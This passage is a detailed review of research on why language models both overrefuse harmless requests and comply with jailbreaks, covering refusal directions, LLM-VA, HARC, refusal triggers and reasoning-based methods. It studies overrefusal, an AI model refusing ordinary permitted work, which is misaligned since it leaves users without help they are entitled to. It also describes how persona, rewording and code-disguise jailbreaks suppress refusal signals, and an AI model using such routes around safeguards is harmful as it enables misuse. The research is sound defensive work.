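On plain requests it did much worse than the best dedicated guard models. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared several detectors on prompts without jailbreaks. With the alarm set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, Latent Guard caught 57.6% of harmful ones and Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2%, though another guard model, ShieldGemma, caught only 30.4%. A detector of this kind has a threshold too, and a developer who uses it to overrule refusals will meet the same two errors again.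 Later designs may do better. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* introduces a detector that follows the harm signal from layer to layer, and reports a score of 98.4 on jailbreak detection, compared with 96.9 for the best guard model it tested. (The score, F1, combines missed attacks and false alarms, with 100 as the maximum.)

### How separate the signals are

The harm signal seems to exist independently of refusal. Llorente-Saguer studied 12 small models from four families. Each family included a base model, a chat model and a chat model from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. In each model, he found a direction that separated harmful from harmless prompts, and he measured the separation by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The average was 0.982, and the versions without refusal differed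 from the ordinary chat models by at most 0.003. Base models did about as well, so most of the signal seems to come from general training on text, before any safety training.

A high AUROC doesn't prove that a model understands harm. *harmfulness directions in olmo* found scores of about 0.9 for OLMo models that had barely begun training, probably because certain words identified the harmful prompts. Formatting can identify them too. In Llorente-Saguer's data, a classifier that looked only at the final punctuation mark would have scored above 0.99, so he removed those marks before measuring. Word cues probably don't fully explain his results, because the directions still averaged at least 0.975 when the harmless prompts were XSTest's borderline ones.

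He also found a problem with citing the angle between two directions as evidence that judgement and refusal are separate, as many papers do. He computed two directions in the same layer of the same model from the same contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, one using the highest activations across all tokens and the other using the last token. They were 73° apart on average, a cosine similarity of about 0.29, yet each still separated harmful from harmless prompts well when applied to the other's activations. Two directions that both track harm can therefore be far from parallel just because they were computed from different tokens. Zhao and colleagues' two directions also come from different tokens, so their low similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, and the argument has to rest mostly on the inversion test.

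*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) finds that a multilingual model detects harm in its middle layers, where its activations carry little information about the prompt's language. The change in activations that accompanies a refusal comes later and is much larger, growing from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Its cosine similarity with the harmfulness direction never exceeds 0.10. This could explain how a model can recognise harm in several languages but refuse reliably in only some.

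### LLM-VA: replacing one score with another

If this view is right, a developer could tie the model's reply more closely to its judgement of harm. *LLM-VA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this by editing the model's weights. The method first trains two simple classifiers on each layer's output, one to separate harmless from harmful prompts and the other to separate prompts the model answers from those it refuses. Each classifier is a support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups. The arrow perpendicular to the first boundary is the benign vector, v_b, and the arrow perpendicular to the second is the answer vector, v_a.

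The two vectors were close to perpendicular in all 12 models the researchers tested. From this they infer that models treat safety and answering as independent decisions, and they attribute both errors to this independence. Their remedy makes the answer score depend on the benign score.

They first choose the layers whose vectors classify prompts accurately and agree best with the model's final state. In each chosen layer, a weight matrix W turns an input x into an output xW. The method replaces W with a new matrix W′ such that, for every input,

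xW′v_a = (σ_a/σ_b) xWv_b.

Here σ_a and σ_b are the standard deviations of the two scores, and their ratio puts both on the same scale. The smallest change to the weights that achieves this is

W′ = W + [(σ_a/σ_b)Wv_b − Wv_a]v_aᵀ.

Multiplying both sides by v_a confirms it. Since v_a has length one, the two Wv_a terms cancel and only the rescaled benign score remains.

Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, an answer score and a benign score, on the same scale, with positive values favouring an answer. A jailbreak might produce (2, −3), which means the model is about to answer even though it has detected harm. The edit replaces the answer score with the benign score, giving (−3, −3). It likewise changes an overrefused prompt from (−1, 2) to (2, 2). The edit would correct both errors as long as the benign score is right.

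Changing one layer alters what later layers receive, so the researchers recompute the vectors and repeat the edit up to 30 times, then keep the version that does best on a validation set. The method needs no gradient-based training.

### What LLM-VA achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. The average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.77, compliance with harmful requests fell by 18.5 percentage points, and overrefusal fell by 22. The edited models kept about 96% of their performance on general tasks but 91.6% on mathematics. The method mainly reduced whichever error was more common in a model: overrefusal in Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 53% of harmless requests but rarely complied with harmful ones, and harmful compliance in Mistral 7B, which complied with 81% of harmful requests.

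The F1 score needs some care. In this study it is

F1 = 2A/(2A + B + C),

where A counts harmless prompts answered, B harmful prompts answered and C harmless prompts refused. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a model that answers everything scores 0.67 and a model that refuses everything scores 0. The original models' 0.56 is therefore lower than the score of a model with no safeguards at all. The separate falls in the two errors are better evidence of improvement than F1.

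The original scores were so low because the researchers chose prompts that models got wrong. This choice also affects the angle between the vectors. If a model made no errors, "harmless" and "answered" would be the same label, and both classifiers would find the same boundary. If it erred on half the prompts in each group, the labels would be unrelated, and nothing would make the boundaries align. The published error rates imply a correlation between the labels of about 0.45 for Llama 3.1 and −0.12 for Mistral. The correlation would be much higher in ordinary use, where these models are right far more often.

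So the test set probably makes the two decisions look more independent than they are. This can't be the full explanation, because the vectors were close to perpendicular even in Llama, where the labels were clearly related. Some selection is also unavoidable, because researchers need errors to distinguish judgement from reply, as Zhao and colleagues did. But they can't tell from a sample full of errors how often judgement and reply differ in practice.

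Scores measured along perpendicular vectors aren't necessarily independent. Suppose harmless prompts produce activations near (2, 2) and harmful ones near (−2, −2). The two coordinate axes are perpendicular, yet either coordinate predicts the other. The perpendicular vectors therefore don't support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the answer score carries no information about harm.

### Transfer to other benchmarks

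The edited models did less well on prompts from sources the method had not used. Across five other benchmarks, average F1 rose only from 0.70 to 0.73, improving in nine models and falling in three. Compliance with the plain harmful requests in AdvBench, an older benchmark, increased in nine of the 12 models. In Llama 3.1, it rose from 0.6% to 7.7%.

OR-Bench contains both harmless and harmful prompts, so its results can be used to estimate the separation, d′, before and after the edit. The table covers five of the models.

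| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered | Separation (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 4B | 58.8% → 18.7% | 2.1% → 7.6% | 1.80 → 2.32 |
| Phi-4 15B | 72.7% → 53.4% | 4.0% → 3.8% | 1.15 → 1.69 |
| Qwen3 8B | 44.1% → 40.7% | 3.2% → 3.8% | 2.00 → 2.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.2% → 46.9% | 3.1% → 5.8% | 1.92 → 1.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.3% → 37.3% | 48.7% → 17.3% | 1.49 → 1.27 |

The edit improved the separation in the two Phi-4 models. In Mistral, it mostly moved the threshold towards refusal, which made the model safer but increased overrefusal. Averaged over all 12 models, d′ barely changed, going from 1.80 to 1.84.

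Zhang and colleagues attribute the uneven transfer partly to disagreement over what counts as harmful. They cite earlier work in which nearly half of the OR-Bench prompts would count as harmful under stricter criteria. Transfer may also be uneven because the benign vector learned features of its training sources. The harmful prompts came from one benchmark and the harmless ones from two others, and Llorente-Saguer's punctuation marks show how easily a classifier can exploit such a difference. An edit that ties the reply to a flawed judgement will carry the flaws into the reply.

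The method is also hard to apply to models that reason at length before replying, as many current models do, because the answer vector can only be read after the reasoning, which varies from one run to the next.

### HARC: training the two signals to appear together

Chua and colleagues first compare the harmfulness and refusal directions across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer model from 2024. The two directions are most alike around layer 12 and diverge from about layer 20 to layer 28. The researchers expect that a jailbreak could suppress refusal in these late layers without affecting the harm signal.

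Successful jailbreaks from three families affected the harm and refusal signals differently at layer 27. Persona attacks, which ask the model to play an unrestricted character, left the harm signal high but suppressed the refusal signal. Attacks that reword the request lowered the harm signal but left the refusal signal active. Attacks that disguise the request as a programming task suppressed both signals, so the prompts looked much like harmless ones.

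The reworded requests are hard to explain on a simple version of this view, in which the refusal signal decides whether the model refuses, because these attacks succeeded even though the signal was active. Either the measured direction captures only part of the decision, or later processing can override it.

Chua and colleagues then took the same measurements over the first 32 tokens of the reply. For the persona and rewording attacks, both signals were strong again. The model apparently detects the harm in what it is writing, but only after it has begun to answer. This gives a defence a second chance to use the harm signal.

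HARC, their training method, uses both chances. At a chosen layer, let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the prompt's activations and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the corresponding figure for refusal. For a harmful prompt, the coupling loss is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref),

where m is a target that both similarities should reach. For a harmless prompt it is

L = max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref),

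so both should be zero or less. Training changes the model to reduce this loss, and a matching loss applies to the reply.

If m = 0.5, a harmful prompt with p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1 has a loss of 0.4, all of it from the weak refusal signal, so training strengthens refusal. A harmless prompt with p_harm = −0.1 and p_ref = 0.2 has a loss of 0.2, so training weakens refusal. The model overrefuses this second prompt even though it already represents it as harmless. The loss thus addresses both errors directly. It trains the two signals to appear together, but no term in it makes one cause the other.

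Of the two remaining terms, one trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests, and the other keeps its replies to harmless prompts close to the original model's. The researchers train only a small set of added weights, and they recompute the directions every 200 steps because training shifts them.

### Robustness with and without overrefusal

Chua and colleagues tested HARC against four attack families: persuasion, automated rewriting, nested fiction and code. They measured overrefusal on XSTest. The table gives the average attack success rate, the share of XSTest's harmless prompts refused, and the separation that these two figures imply.

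| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: attacks | XSTest refusals | d′ | Qwen 2.5 7B: attacks | XSTest refusals | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 10.9% | 1.4 | 63.2% | 9.1% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 1.7 | 25.7% | 33.9% | 1.1 |
| DPO | 6.7% | 48.8% | 1.5 | 32.4% | 16.5% | 1.4 |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 0.3 | 1.9% | 100% | cannot be computed |
| Circuit Breakers | 12.0% | 11.3% | 2.4 | 50.9% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
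| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 3.1 | 13.3% | 2.6% | 3.1 |
| HARC with DPO | 1.5% | 10.0% | 3.5 | 26.0% | 5.7% | 2.2 |

DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model on pairs of replies in which one is better than the other. On Llama it cut attack success to 6.7%, lower than HARC, but the model then refused nearly half of the harmless prompts. The separation hardly changed, so DPO's robustness came almost entirely from a lower threshold for refusing. RepBend, which retrains the model to bend its internal representations along learned safety directions, made Qwen refuse every harmless prompt in the test, so the model's robustness had no practical value.

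HARC reduced both errors in both models, which moving a threshold cannot do. The models' general abilities stayed about the same. On CoCoNot, a second test of overrefusal, refusals fell from 9.4% to 4.2% in Qwen but rose from 7.4% to 8.1% in Llama.

Ordinary fine-tuning is the most informative comparison because it used the same training prompts as HARC. In Llama, it more than doubled overrefusal on XSTest, while HARC cut overrefusal by two thirds, from 10.9% to 3.5%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the coupling loss, because ordinary fine-tuning also lacked the term that keeps harmless replies close to the original model's. But that term can only hold overrefusal near its original level, so the coupling loss probably caused some of the reduction.

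Methods other than coupling can also improve the separation. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to divert its activations from their usual course when a request is harmful, cut attack success on Llama from 43% to 12% with almost no change in XSTest refusals. It improved Qwen's robustness much less.

Adding DPO to HARC raised overrefusal. In Llama, XSTest refusals went from 3.5% back to 10.0% and CoCoNot refusals from 8.1% to 19.5%, while attack success fell further, from 9.2% to 1.5%. In Qwen, overrefusal and attack success were both worse than with HARC alone, with attack success rising from 13.3% to 26.0%. DPO seems to make Llama more likely to refuse in general, but that doesn't explain the result in Qwen.

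All of these figures come from fixed attacks. Neither Chua and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested their methods against an attacker who knew about the defence. Chua and colleagues found that retraining a HARC model on harmful examples soon undid its protection. Zhao and colleagues found that the harm signal survives such retraining, so the link between the model's judgement and its reply may be more fragile than the judgement itself.

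### Harm the model does not register

Strengthening the link between judging harm and refusing does not help when the model does not represent the harm. The clearest case is requests disguised as code. HARC reduced the success rate of these attacks only from 35.0% to 29.0% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 41.7% to 34.0% in Qwen, while it cut the success rate of persuasion attacks to 4% or less in both models. Even after training, the disguised prompts remained among the harmless ones on both the harmfulness and refusal directions. In the opening calculation, the disguise lowers j, and removing e cannot restore it.

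Chua and colleagues explain this by saying that the coupling loss gives almost no training signal for prompts whose activations are nearly perpendicular to both directions. But the loss as they define it does not behave that way, because cosine similarity responds most to a change in activations when they are perpendicular to the direction being compared. A likelier explanation is that HARC learned from other kinds of prompts. Its training taught the model to show neither a harm signal nor a refusal signal on prompts whose activations look harmless, and a successful disguise makes a harmful request look like one of those.

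In Llama 3.1 70B, HARC cut the code attack's success rate from 68.8% to 24.2%, a much larger reduction than in the 8B model, though the other three attacks fell below 1%. The larger model may recognise more of what the disguise hides, but it is also better at following the disguised instructions, and before HARC the attack succeeded almost twice as often as it did in the 8B model.

Chua and colleagues suggest including disguised requests among the prompts used to compute the directions. This could work only if the model's activations differ between a disguised request and a genuine programming task. They do differ, at least weakly, during the reply. In the original Llama 3.1 8B, replies to the code attack differed from harmless replies along the harmfulness and refusal directions, though much less than openly harmful replies did.

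## The view that training on surface cues causes both errors

Disguising a harmful request as a programming task changes its wording and form but not its purpose. If the disguise works, the model was probably using wording and form to recognise harm. That would also explain overrefusal, since a harmless question about killing a computer process contains a word that often appears in harmful ones. On this view, both errors arise because alarming cues and harmful purposes nearly always occur together in safety training. Better examples could teach the model to distinguish alarming cues from harmful purposes, which would help it separate harmful requests from harmless ones and reduce both errors.

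Suppose a model's refusal score is

s = a·m + b·u,

where m is 1 if the request has a harmful purpose and 0 if not, and u is 1 if it contains an alarming cue and 0 if not. Training sets the weights a and b, and the model refuses when s exceeds 2. If the training data contain only openly harmful requests (m = u = 1) and everyday ones (m = u = 0), any two weights that add up to 4 fit the data equally well. The weights still matter for other prompts.

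| Prompt | Score if a = 3, b = 1 | Score if a = 1, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 0, answers | 0, answers |
| Openly harmful | 4, refuses | 4, refuses |
| Borderline | 1, answers | 3, refuses |
| Harmful but innocently worded | 3, refuses | 1, answers |

With a = 1 and b = 3, the model makes both errors. No single threshold corrects both, because it would have to be above 3 to allow the borderline prompt and below 1 to refuse the innocently worded one. Shifting weight from the cue to the purpose corrects both. The assumption about training data is plausible, since *Intent Laundering* (2026) finds that safety datasets overuse alarming cues.

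### Tying refusal to a word

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested whether training can attach refusal to a single word. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 256 harmful prompts, with answers that explained the danger but left out the stock apology ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request"). They then trained five more versions, each with an apology added only to the answers for prompts containing one chosen word, about 51 of the 256. All the prompts were harmful, so the word gave no information about harm.

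They tested each version on 50 harmless questions per word. The table gives the share that the model answered.

| Word in the question | No apologies in training | Apologies tied to this word | Apologies tied to another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

For every word, the version with apologies tied to that word answered the fewest questions. If the five versions differed only by chance, this would happen about once in 3,000 trials. The effects were modest for four of the words, at three to eight questions out of 50. The drop for "money" was larger but mostly not specific to that word, because compliance fell almost as far when the apologies were tied to other words. The experiment used only harmless questions, so it supports the explanation of overrefusal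 but not the claim that harmful requests without the cue get through.

### Refusal triggers

Cues can be harmless words as well as alarming ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety training also attaches refusal to the harmless parts of harmful prompts. One of its examples asks for help making a video in which actors pose as genuine customers. Asking for help, making a video and endorsing a product are all harmless, but the training answer refuses the whole prompt. The paper calls these cues refusal triggers.

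To extract the triggers, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training prompt and rewrite the prompt without the harm, changing as little else as possible. They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o would answer it. For example, a prompt about breaking into an office filing cabinet to steal documents became a request to open the cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely".

They then gave these rewrites to a version of Llama 3 8B from which another developer had removed refusals, before and after new safety training. The training minimised

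L = α·L_harmful + (1 − α)·L_harmless,

where L_harmful is low when the model refuses harmful prompts, L_harmless is low when it answers harmless ones, and α sets the balance. The table shows refusal rates with α at 0.2, for the triggers and for three increasingly distant versions of them.

| Harmless prompt | Refused before training | Refused after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6% | 71.4% |
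| Same content, new wording | 3.2% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% |

Refusals fell as the prompts became less like the harmful originals. Rewording alone made almost no difference, which suggests that the model had learned to refuse certain topics and activities more than particular words. When α was 1, nothing in training taught the model to answer harmless prompts, and it refused at least 96% of the prompts in every version.

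Xue and colleagues also looked for the triggers' influence in the activations of Llama 2 after safety training with α set to 1. For each harmless question in Koala, a set of everyday requests, they found the closest triggers by cosine similarity at the last token, averaged over the later layers. The questions the model refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered were.

This evidence is weaker than the refusal rates. The model refused about 95% of the triggers, and Zhao and colleagues' work suggests that activations at the end of the input reflect whether a model is about to refuse. Two prompts that the model is about to refuse may therefore have similar activations there even if they have little else in common, so the similarity could be an effect of refusal rather than a cause.

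### Training on harmless counterparts

The usual remedy for overrefusal is to mix everyday instructions into safety training. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 such instructions from the Alpaca dataset with 248 harmless prompts derived from the triggers, each paired with a helpful answer. They tried ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and a variant of fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse even after it has started to comply. The table shows results on the hardest borderline prompts in OR-Bench and the harmful prompts in SORRY-Bench. Each arrow runs from the result with everyday instructions to the result with trigger-derived prompts.

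| Model and training | Borderline prompts refused | Harmful requests answered | Separation (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, fine-tuning | 99.9% → 59.2% | 1.4% → 8.0% | −0.8 → 1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, fine-tuning | 99.6% → 51.6% | 0.5% → 4.9% | 0.0 → 1.6 |
| Llama 2, willing openings | 99.9% → 55.3% | 18.2% → 25.1% | −2.1 → 0.5 |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | 98.5% → 57.1% | 8.2% → 25.3% | −0.8 → 0.5 |

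A negative separation means the model refused borderline prompts more often than harmful ones. This can happen here because the prompts come from different benchmarks and the harmful requests to Llama 2 came with an attack that writes the start of the reply. The triggers widened the separation in all four settings, but harmful compliance also rose in each, by 4 to 17 percentage points, so the threshold moved as well.

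The comparison probably makes the method look better than it is. After fine-tuning with everyday instructions, Llama 3 refused 96% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K benchmark, compared with 1% with triggers. A developer would be very unlikely to release a model that refused 96% of them. Xue and colleagues also write that their method reduces refusals to below the level before safety training, but their results show this in only two of 20 comparisons. They also measured both errors by keyword matching alone.

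A smaller experiment gives better evidence for the mechanism, because it varied only how closely the harmless training prompts matched the harmful ones. With the closest match, Llama 3 refused 21.1% of Koala questions and answered 8.0% of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests. With one detail dropped from the training prompts, the figures were 54.6% and 3.5%, and with several dropped, 60.3% and 4.2%. The model distinguished harmful from harmless requests less well as the match loosened, with separation falling from 2.2 to 1.7 to 1.5, as this view predicts.

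### Training on borderline prompts alone

A developer could also find the harmless prompts that a model is most likely to refuse and train on those. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* with a method called RASS. They generated harmful prompts in seven languages and 12 categories and had a language model rewrite each one into five borderline versions. From these they picked 120 prompts per language that several models refused and used them as reference points.

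RASS then compares activations, after reducing them to a few dimensions. The difference of means gives a direction v, of length one, that points from harmful prompts to the reference prompts. A candidate prompt with reduced activations g gets the score

(g − g_harm)·v / ‖g − g_harm‖,

where g_harm is the average for harmful prompts. This is the cosine similarity between v and the line from the harmful prompts to the candidate. After filtering out prompts that were still harmful, the researchers kept the 100 highest-scoring prompts for each category and language, drawing on several models. The resulting benchmark, MORBench, has 8,400 prompts.

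Pan and colleagues describe these prompts as lying near the model's safety boundary, but the score measures direction, not distance. If harmful prompts lay at (0, 0), reference prompts at (2, 0) and everyday prompts at (6, 0), the reference and everyday prompts would both score 1. The method therefore depends on everyday prompts lying in a somewhat different direction from the reference prompts.

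It worked well on Llama 2. The 7-billion-parameter version's refusal rate rose from 6.0% on the unselected English prompts to 61.3% on MORBench, and the 70-billion version's rose from 5.6% to 35.8%. The rate rose much less in other models, for instance from 5.2% to 8.8% in a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. The Llama 2 models refused at most 16% of MORBench's prompts in Chinese, Italian, French and Japanese.

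The researchers selected another 2,400 prompts for training and used DPO, with GPT-4o's answer as the better reply and the model's own as the worse one. Llama 2's refusal rate on hard OR-Bench prompts fell from 76.5% to 73.8%, compared with 75.1% after training on randomly chosen borderline prompts. Its refusal rate on MORBench fell from 32.6% to 31.8%. Qwen 2.5 improved by similar amounts.

The paper concludes that RASS preserves safety, but the tests after training used only OR-Bench and MORBench. These benchmarks measure overrefusal, so their results can't show whether training widened the separation between harmful and harmless requests or just moved the refusal threshold. Even if the whole improvement came from moving the threshold, it would have moved by less than 0.1 standard deviations, which would raise a harmful compliance rate of 5% to about 6%.

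A stronger dose of the same training could do more damage, because the training set contained no harmful prompts. The model in the opening example with a = 1 and b = 3 gives borderline prompts a score of 3. Training it to answer them might shift weight from the cue to the purpose, as the developer intends, but other changes fit the examples just as well:

- The threshold could rise to 3.5. Openly harmful requests would still score 4, but their safety margin would shrink from 2 to 0.5.
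- The weight on the cue could fall to 1 while the weight on the purpose stayed at 1. Openly harmful requests would then score 2, which no longer exceeds the threshold, and the model would answer them.

Adding refusals of openly harmful requests would rule out the second change but not the first. A better safeguard is to match each borderline prompt with a harmful one that contains the same cues. Their scores then differ by exactly a, the weight on purpose, so the model can separate them clearly only by increasing that weight. The trigger method pairs prompts this way, since each harmless prompt comes from a harmful one in the same training set. This may be why it widened the separation with so few examples.

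### Leaving out the apology

Kim and Kim reduced overrefusal without training on borderline prompts. Most answers in safety training open with an apology, then explain why the request is harmful. The apology is much the same for every harmful prompt, so a model can learn to produce it in response to whatever those prompts share, including alarming words. The explanation depends on the request, so a model learning to write that counterfeiting money is illegal has to pay attention to what the user wants to do.

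They trained base models on 1,024 everyday instructions and 256 harmful prompts, varying only the answers to the harmful ones. The table gives results for two models. Borderline prompts came from XSTest and OKTest, and a strict judge counted evasive or partial answers as refusals. Harmful compliance is averaged over four jailbreak-style benchmarks: HarmBench, JailbreakBench, WildJailbreak and SORRY-Bench.

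| Answers to harmful prompts | Llama 3.1 8B: borderline refused | Harmful answered | d′ | Mistral 7B: borderline refused | Harmful answered | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology only | 54% | 25% | 0.6 | 45% | 27% | 0.7 |
| Apology and explanation | 60% | 21% | 0.6 | 48% | 16% | 1.0 |
| Explanation only | 35% | 20% | 1.2 | 24% | 15% | 1.7 |

Dropping the apology cut overrefusal sharply and left harmful compliance almost unchanged, so it widened the gap between compliance with harmless and harmful requests. Llama's harmful compliance stayed at 25% on HarmBench, fell from 11% to 8% on JailbreakBench and from 19% to 17% on WildJailbreak, and rose from 27% to 29% on SORRY-Bench.

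The results are less favourable for direct harmful requests. On the MaliciousInstruct benchmark, compliance rose from 2% to 6% in Llama and from 0% to 6% in Mistral. Llama's separation on those requests rose only from 1.8 to 1.9, so most of the change there was in the threshold. The increase in compliance depends partly on the judge. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, compliance rose from 0% to 2% in Llama and stayed at 0% in Mistral.

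Several variations suggest that using the same opening every time matters more than what the opening says. Moving Llama's apology from the beginning of the answer to the end cut refusals of borderline prompts from 60% to 44%, and varying its wording among 15 alternatives cut them to 45%. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation raised refusals from 35% to 55%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. The result fits Qi and colleagues' hypothesis about the first few tokens of a reply, since a stock opening lets the model commit to a refusal before it writes anything specific about the request.

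Kim and Kim also checked which words in a prompt influenced Llama's choice of opening by blanking out one token at a time and measuring how much the model's uncertainty about its first word changed. In the version trained with apologies, the influential token was a risky word in 61% of 79 XSTest prompts and a word relevant to the request's meaning in 9%. In the version trained on explanations alone, it was a relevant word in 99%. The researchers sorted the words by hand, so the categories involve some judgement, but the difference is large.

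When the explanations named the requested action, refusals of borderline prompts fell further, to 25% in Llama and 16% in Mistral, and harmful compliance on MaliciousInstruct was 5% and 8%. Dropping the apology also helped in models with 70 and 72 billion parameters and with up to 2,048 harmful training prompts. All of these were base models that the researchers trained themselves, so it is uncertain how much the change would help a commercial assistant with far more safety training.

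### Reasoning before answering

If surface cues mislead a model because it replies too quickly, letting it reason first might help. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes safety failures partly to models having to respond instantly, and partly to their having to infer the rules from labelled examples, which leads to poor decision boundaries. OpenAI therefore taught a model the text of the safety rules and trained it to reason about them before replying.

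OpenAI began with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It put the relevant rules in the system prompt, collected the model's reasoning and answers, and removed the rules from the prompts. Training on these examples taught the model to recall the rules without seeing them. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, in which a second model, which was given the rules, scored the answers.

OpenAI reported that the resulting model, o1, did better than GPT-4o on both XSTest, which measures overrefusal, and StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to jailbreaks. In one example, o1 decoded a harmful request written in a simple cipher, recognised its purpose and refused. The encoded text contained no alarming words that could have triggered the refusal. Because the two models differ in other ways, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from deliberative alignment and how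 much from o1's greater general ability.

Reasoning helps only if it can change the reply. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar argue that reasoning about safety is often a "rubber stamp" for an answer the model has already reached. They gave four open reasoning models 1,000 harmful prompts and found that the reasoning rarely explored harmful possibilities. When it did, the answer tended to be harmful too. We would expect the same pattern if the reasoning determined the answer, so the finding doesn't establish their claim.

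Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, provide stronger evidence. They trained a simple classifier on activations at the first token of the reasoning in four open models, including Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The classifier predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. They also cut the reasoning off at various points and had the model finish several times from each point. After the first 20%, the outcome rarely varied.

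They then compared each model with its reasoning on and off. The usual outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, and where it changed, no model improved on both errors. Reasoning made three of the models more compliant overall and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse, so it seems mainly to have moved the threshold for refusal.

Training models to reason better about safety gave mixed results. Ri and colleagues tested six such methods on the four models, and none of the 24 combinations of method and model reduced both errors. The table shows four of them. STAR-1 trains on 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies. ThinkSafe trains on reasoning that the model itself writes while the researchers steer it towards refusal. RAPO rewards the model for matching its level of safety analysis to the prompt's risk.

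| Model and method | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Separation (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, ThinkSafe | 86.9% → 30.9% | 6.0% → 44.6% | 0.4 → 0.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B, RAPO | 70.6% → 17.7% | 21.2% → 49.9% | 0.3 → 0.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, RAPO | 26.5% → 44.0% | 44.9% → 67.5% | 0.8 → −0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, STAR-1 | 26.5% → 71.7% | 44.9% → 14.8% | 0.8 → 0.5 |

STAR-1 is meant to make models safer, but it acted as a jailbreak on GPT-OSS-20B, reducing overrefusal by two thirds and nearly tripling harmful compliance. One possible reason is that STAR-1's examples come from another model. Ri and colleagues found that training on such examples weakened the early signal that predicts refusal. RAPO did widen the separation in Olmo, even though overrefusal rose, so a method can make a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones without reducing both errors.

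### SEAR's competing rewards

Kim and Kumar try to make reasoning more useful by rewarding a model for exploring harmful interpretations before it gives a safe answer. They expect this to help with ambiguous requests, because the model can consider what a harmful reading would involve instead of refusing at the first sign of one. Their method, SEAR, uses reinforcement learning with two rewards that pull in opposite directions. For a harmful prompt, with reasoning z and answer y, the rewards are

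r_reasoning = min(M(z), 0.3) and r_answer = 1 − M(y),

where M is the highest harm score from a moderation classifier, a program that rates text for harmful content. The cap of 0.3 removes any incentive to make the reasoning more harmful than that. Harmless prompts, which make up half of the training set, earn a reward only for a helpful answer. About a tenth of them come from OR-Bench.

In an early version of SEAR, the researchers added the reward for the model's reasoning to the reward for its answer and gave every token the total. If the reasoning scored 0.5 for harm and the answer 0.1, the rewards were 0.3 and 0.9, so every token received 1.2. The model couldn't learn how much each part had contributed to the total. Its reasoning became steadily more harmful, and its answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. SEAR now gives the reasoning tokens only the reasoning reward and the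 answer tokens only the answer reward, which solved the problem.

The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and summarised its performance as

Q = √[(D² + C²)/2],

where D is the share of attacks it resisted, averaged over two automated attack families, and C is the share of borderline prompts it answered. SEAR scored 0.930. The same training with a reward only for safe answers scored 0.892, and the version with the rewards added together scored 0.910.

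Q is a poor measure of separation because it is too high for lopsided results. A model that refuses everything has D = 1 and C = 0, and scores 0.707, more than a model that gets 70% right on both. A score of 0.930 does mean that D and C are both at least 85%, which is good for such a small model. But SEAR's lead over the simpler training could come from either a wider separation or a better-placed threshold.

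Kim and Kumar also tested an attack that replaces the start of the model's reasoning with harmful text. On the ClearHarm benchmark, SEAR's answers had an average safety score of 0.901, compared with 0.869 after training with only the answer reward and 0.610 for Qwen3 1.7B, a model of similar size. Most of SEAR's advantage over Qwen3 doesn't depend on the competing rewards, since training with only the answer reward achieved it too.

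SEAR's reasoning stayed relevant to the prompt, which the researchers take as evidence that it isn't just a formality. But reasoning can be relevant without influencing the answer. Cutting the reasoning off at different points, as Ri and colleagues did with other models, would test its influence more directly.

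## The view that a prompt alone cannot settle the hardest cases

Training a model to look past surface cues works only if a harmful purpose leaves some trace in the request, and sometimes it leaves none. A hospital's security engineer and a criminal might paste in the same malicious program and ask how it survives a restart. The engineer wants to remove it and the criminal wants to copy the technique, but the model receives identical text. Biology has similar cases. As Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and people planning harm can make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

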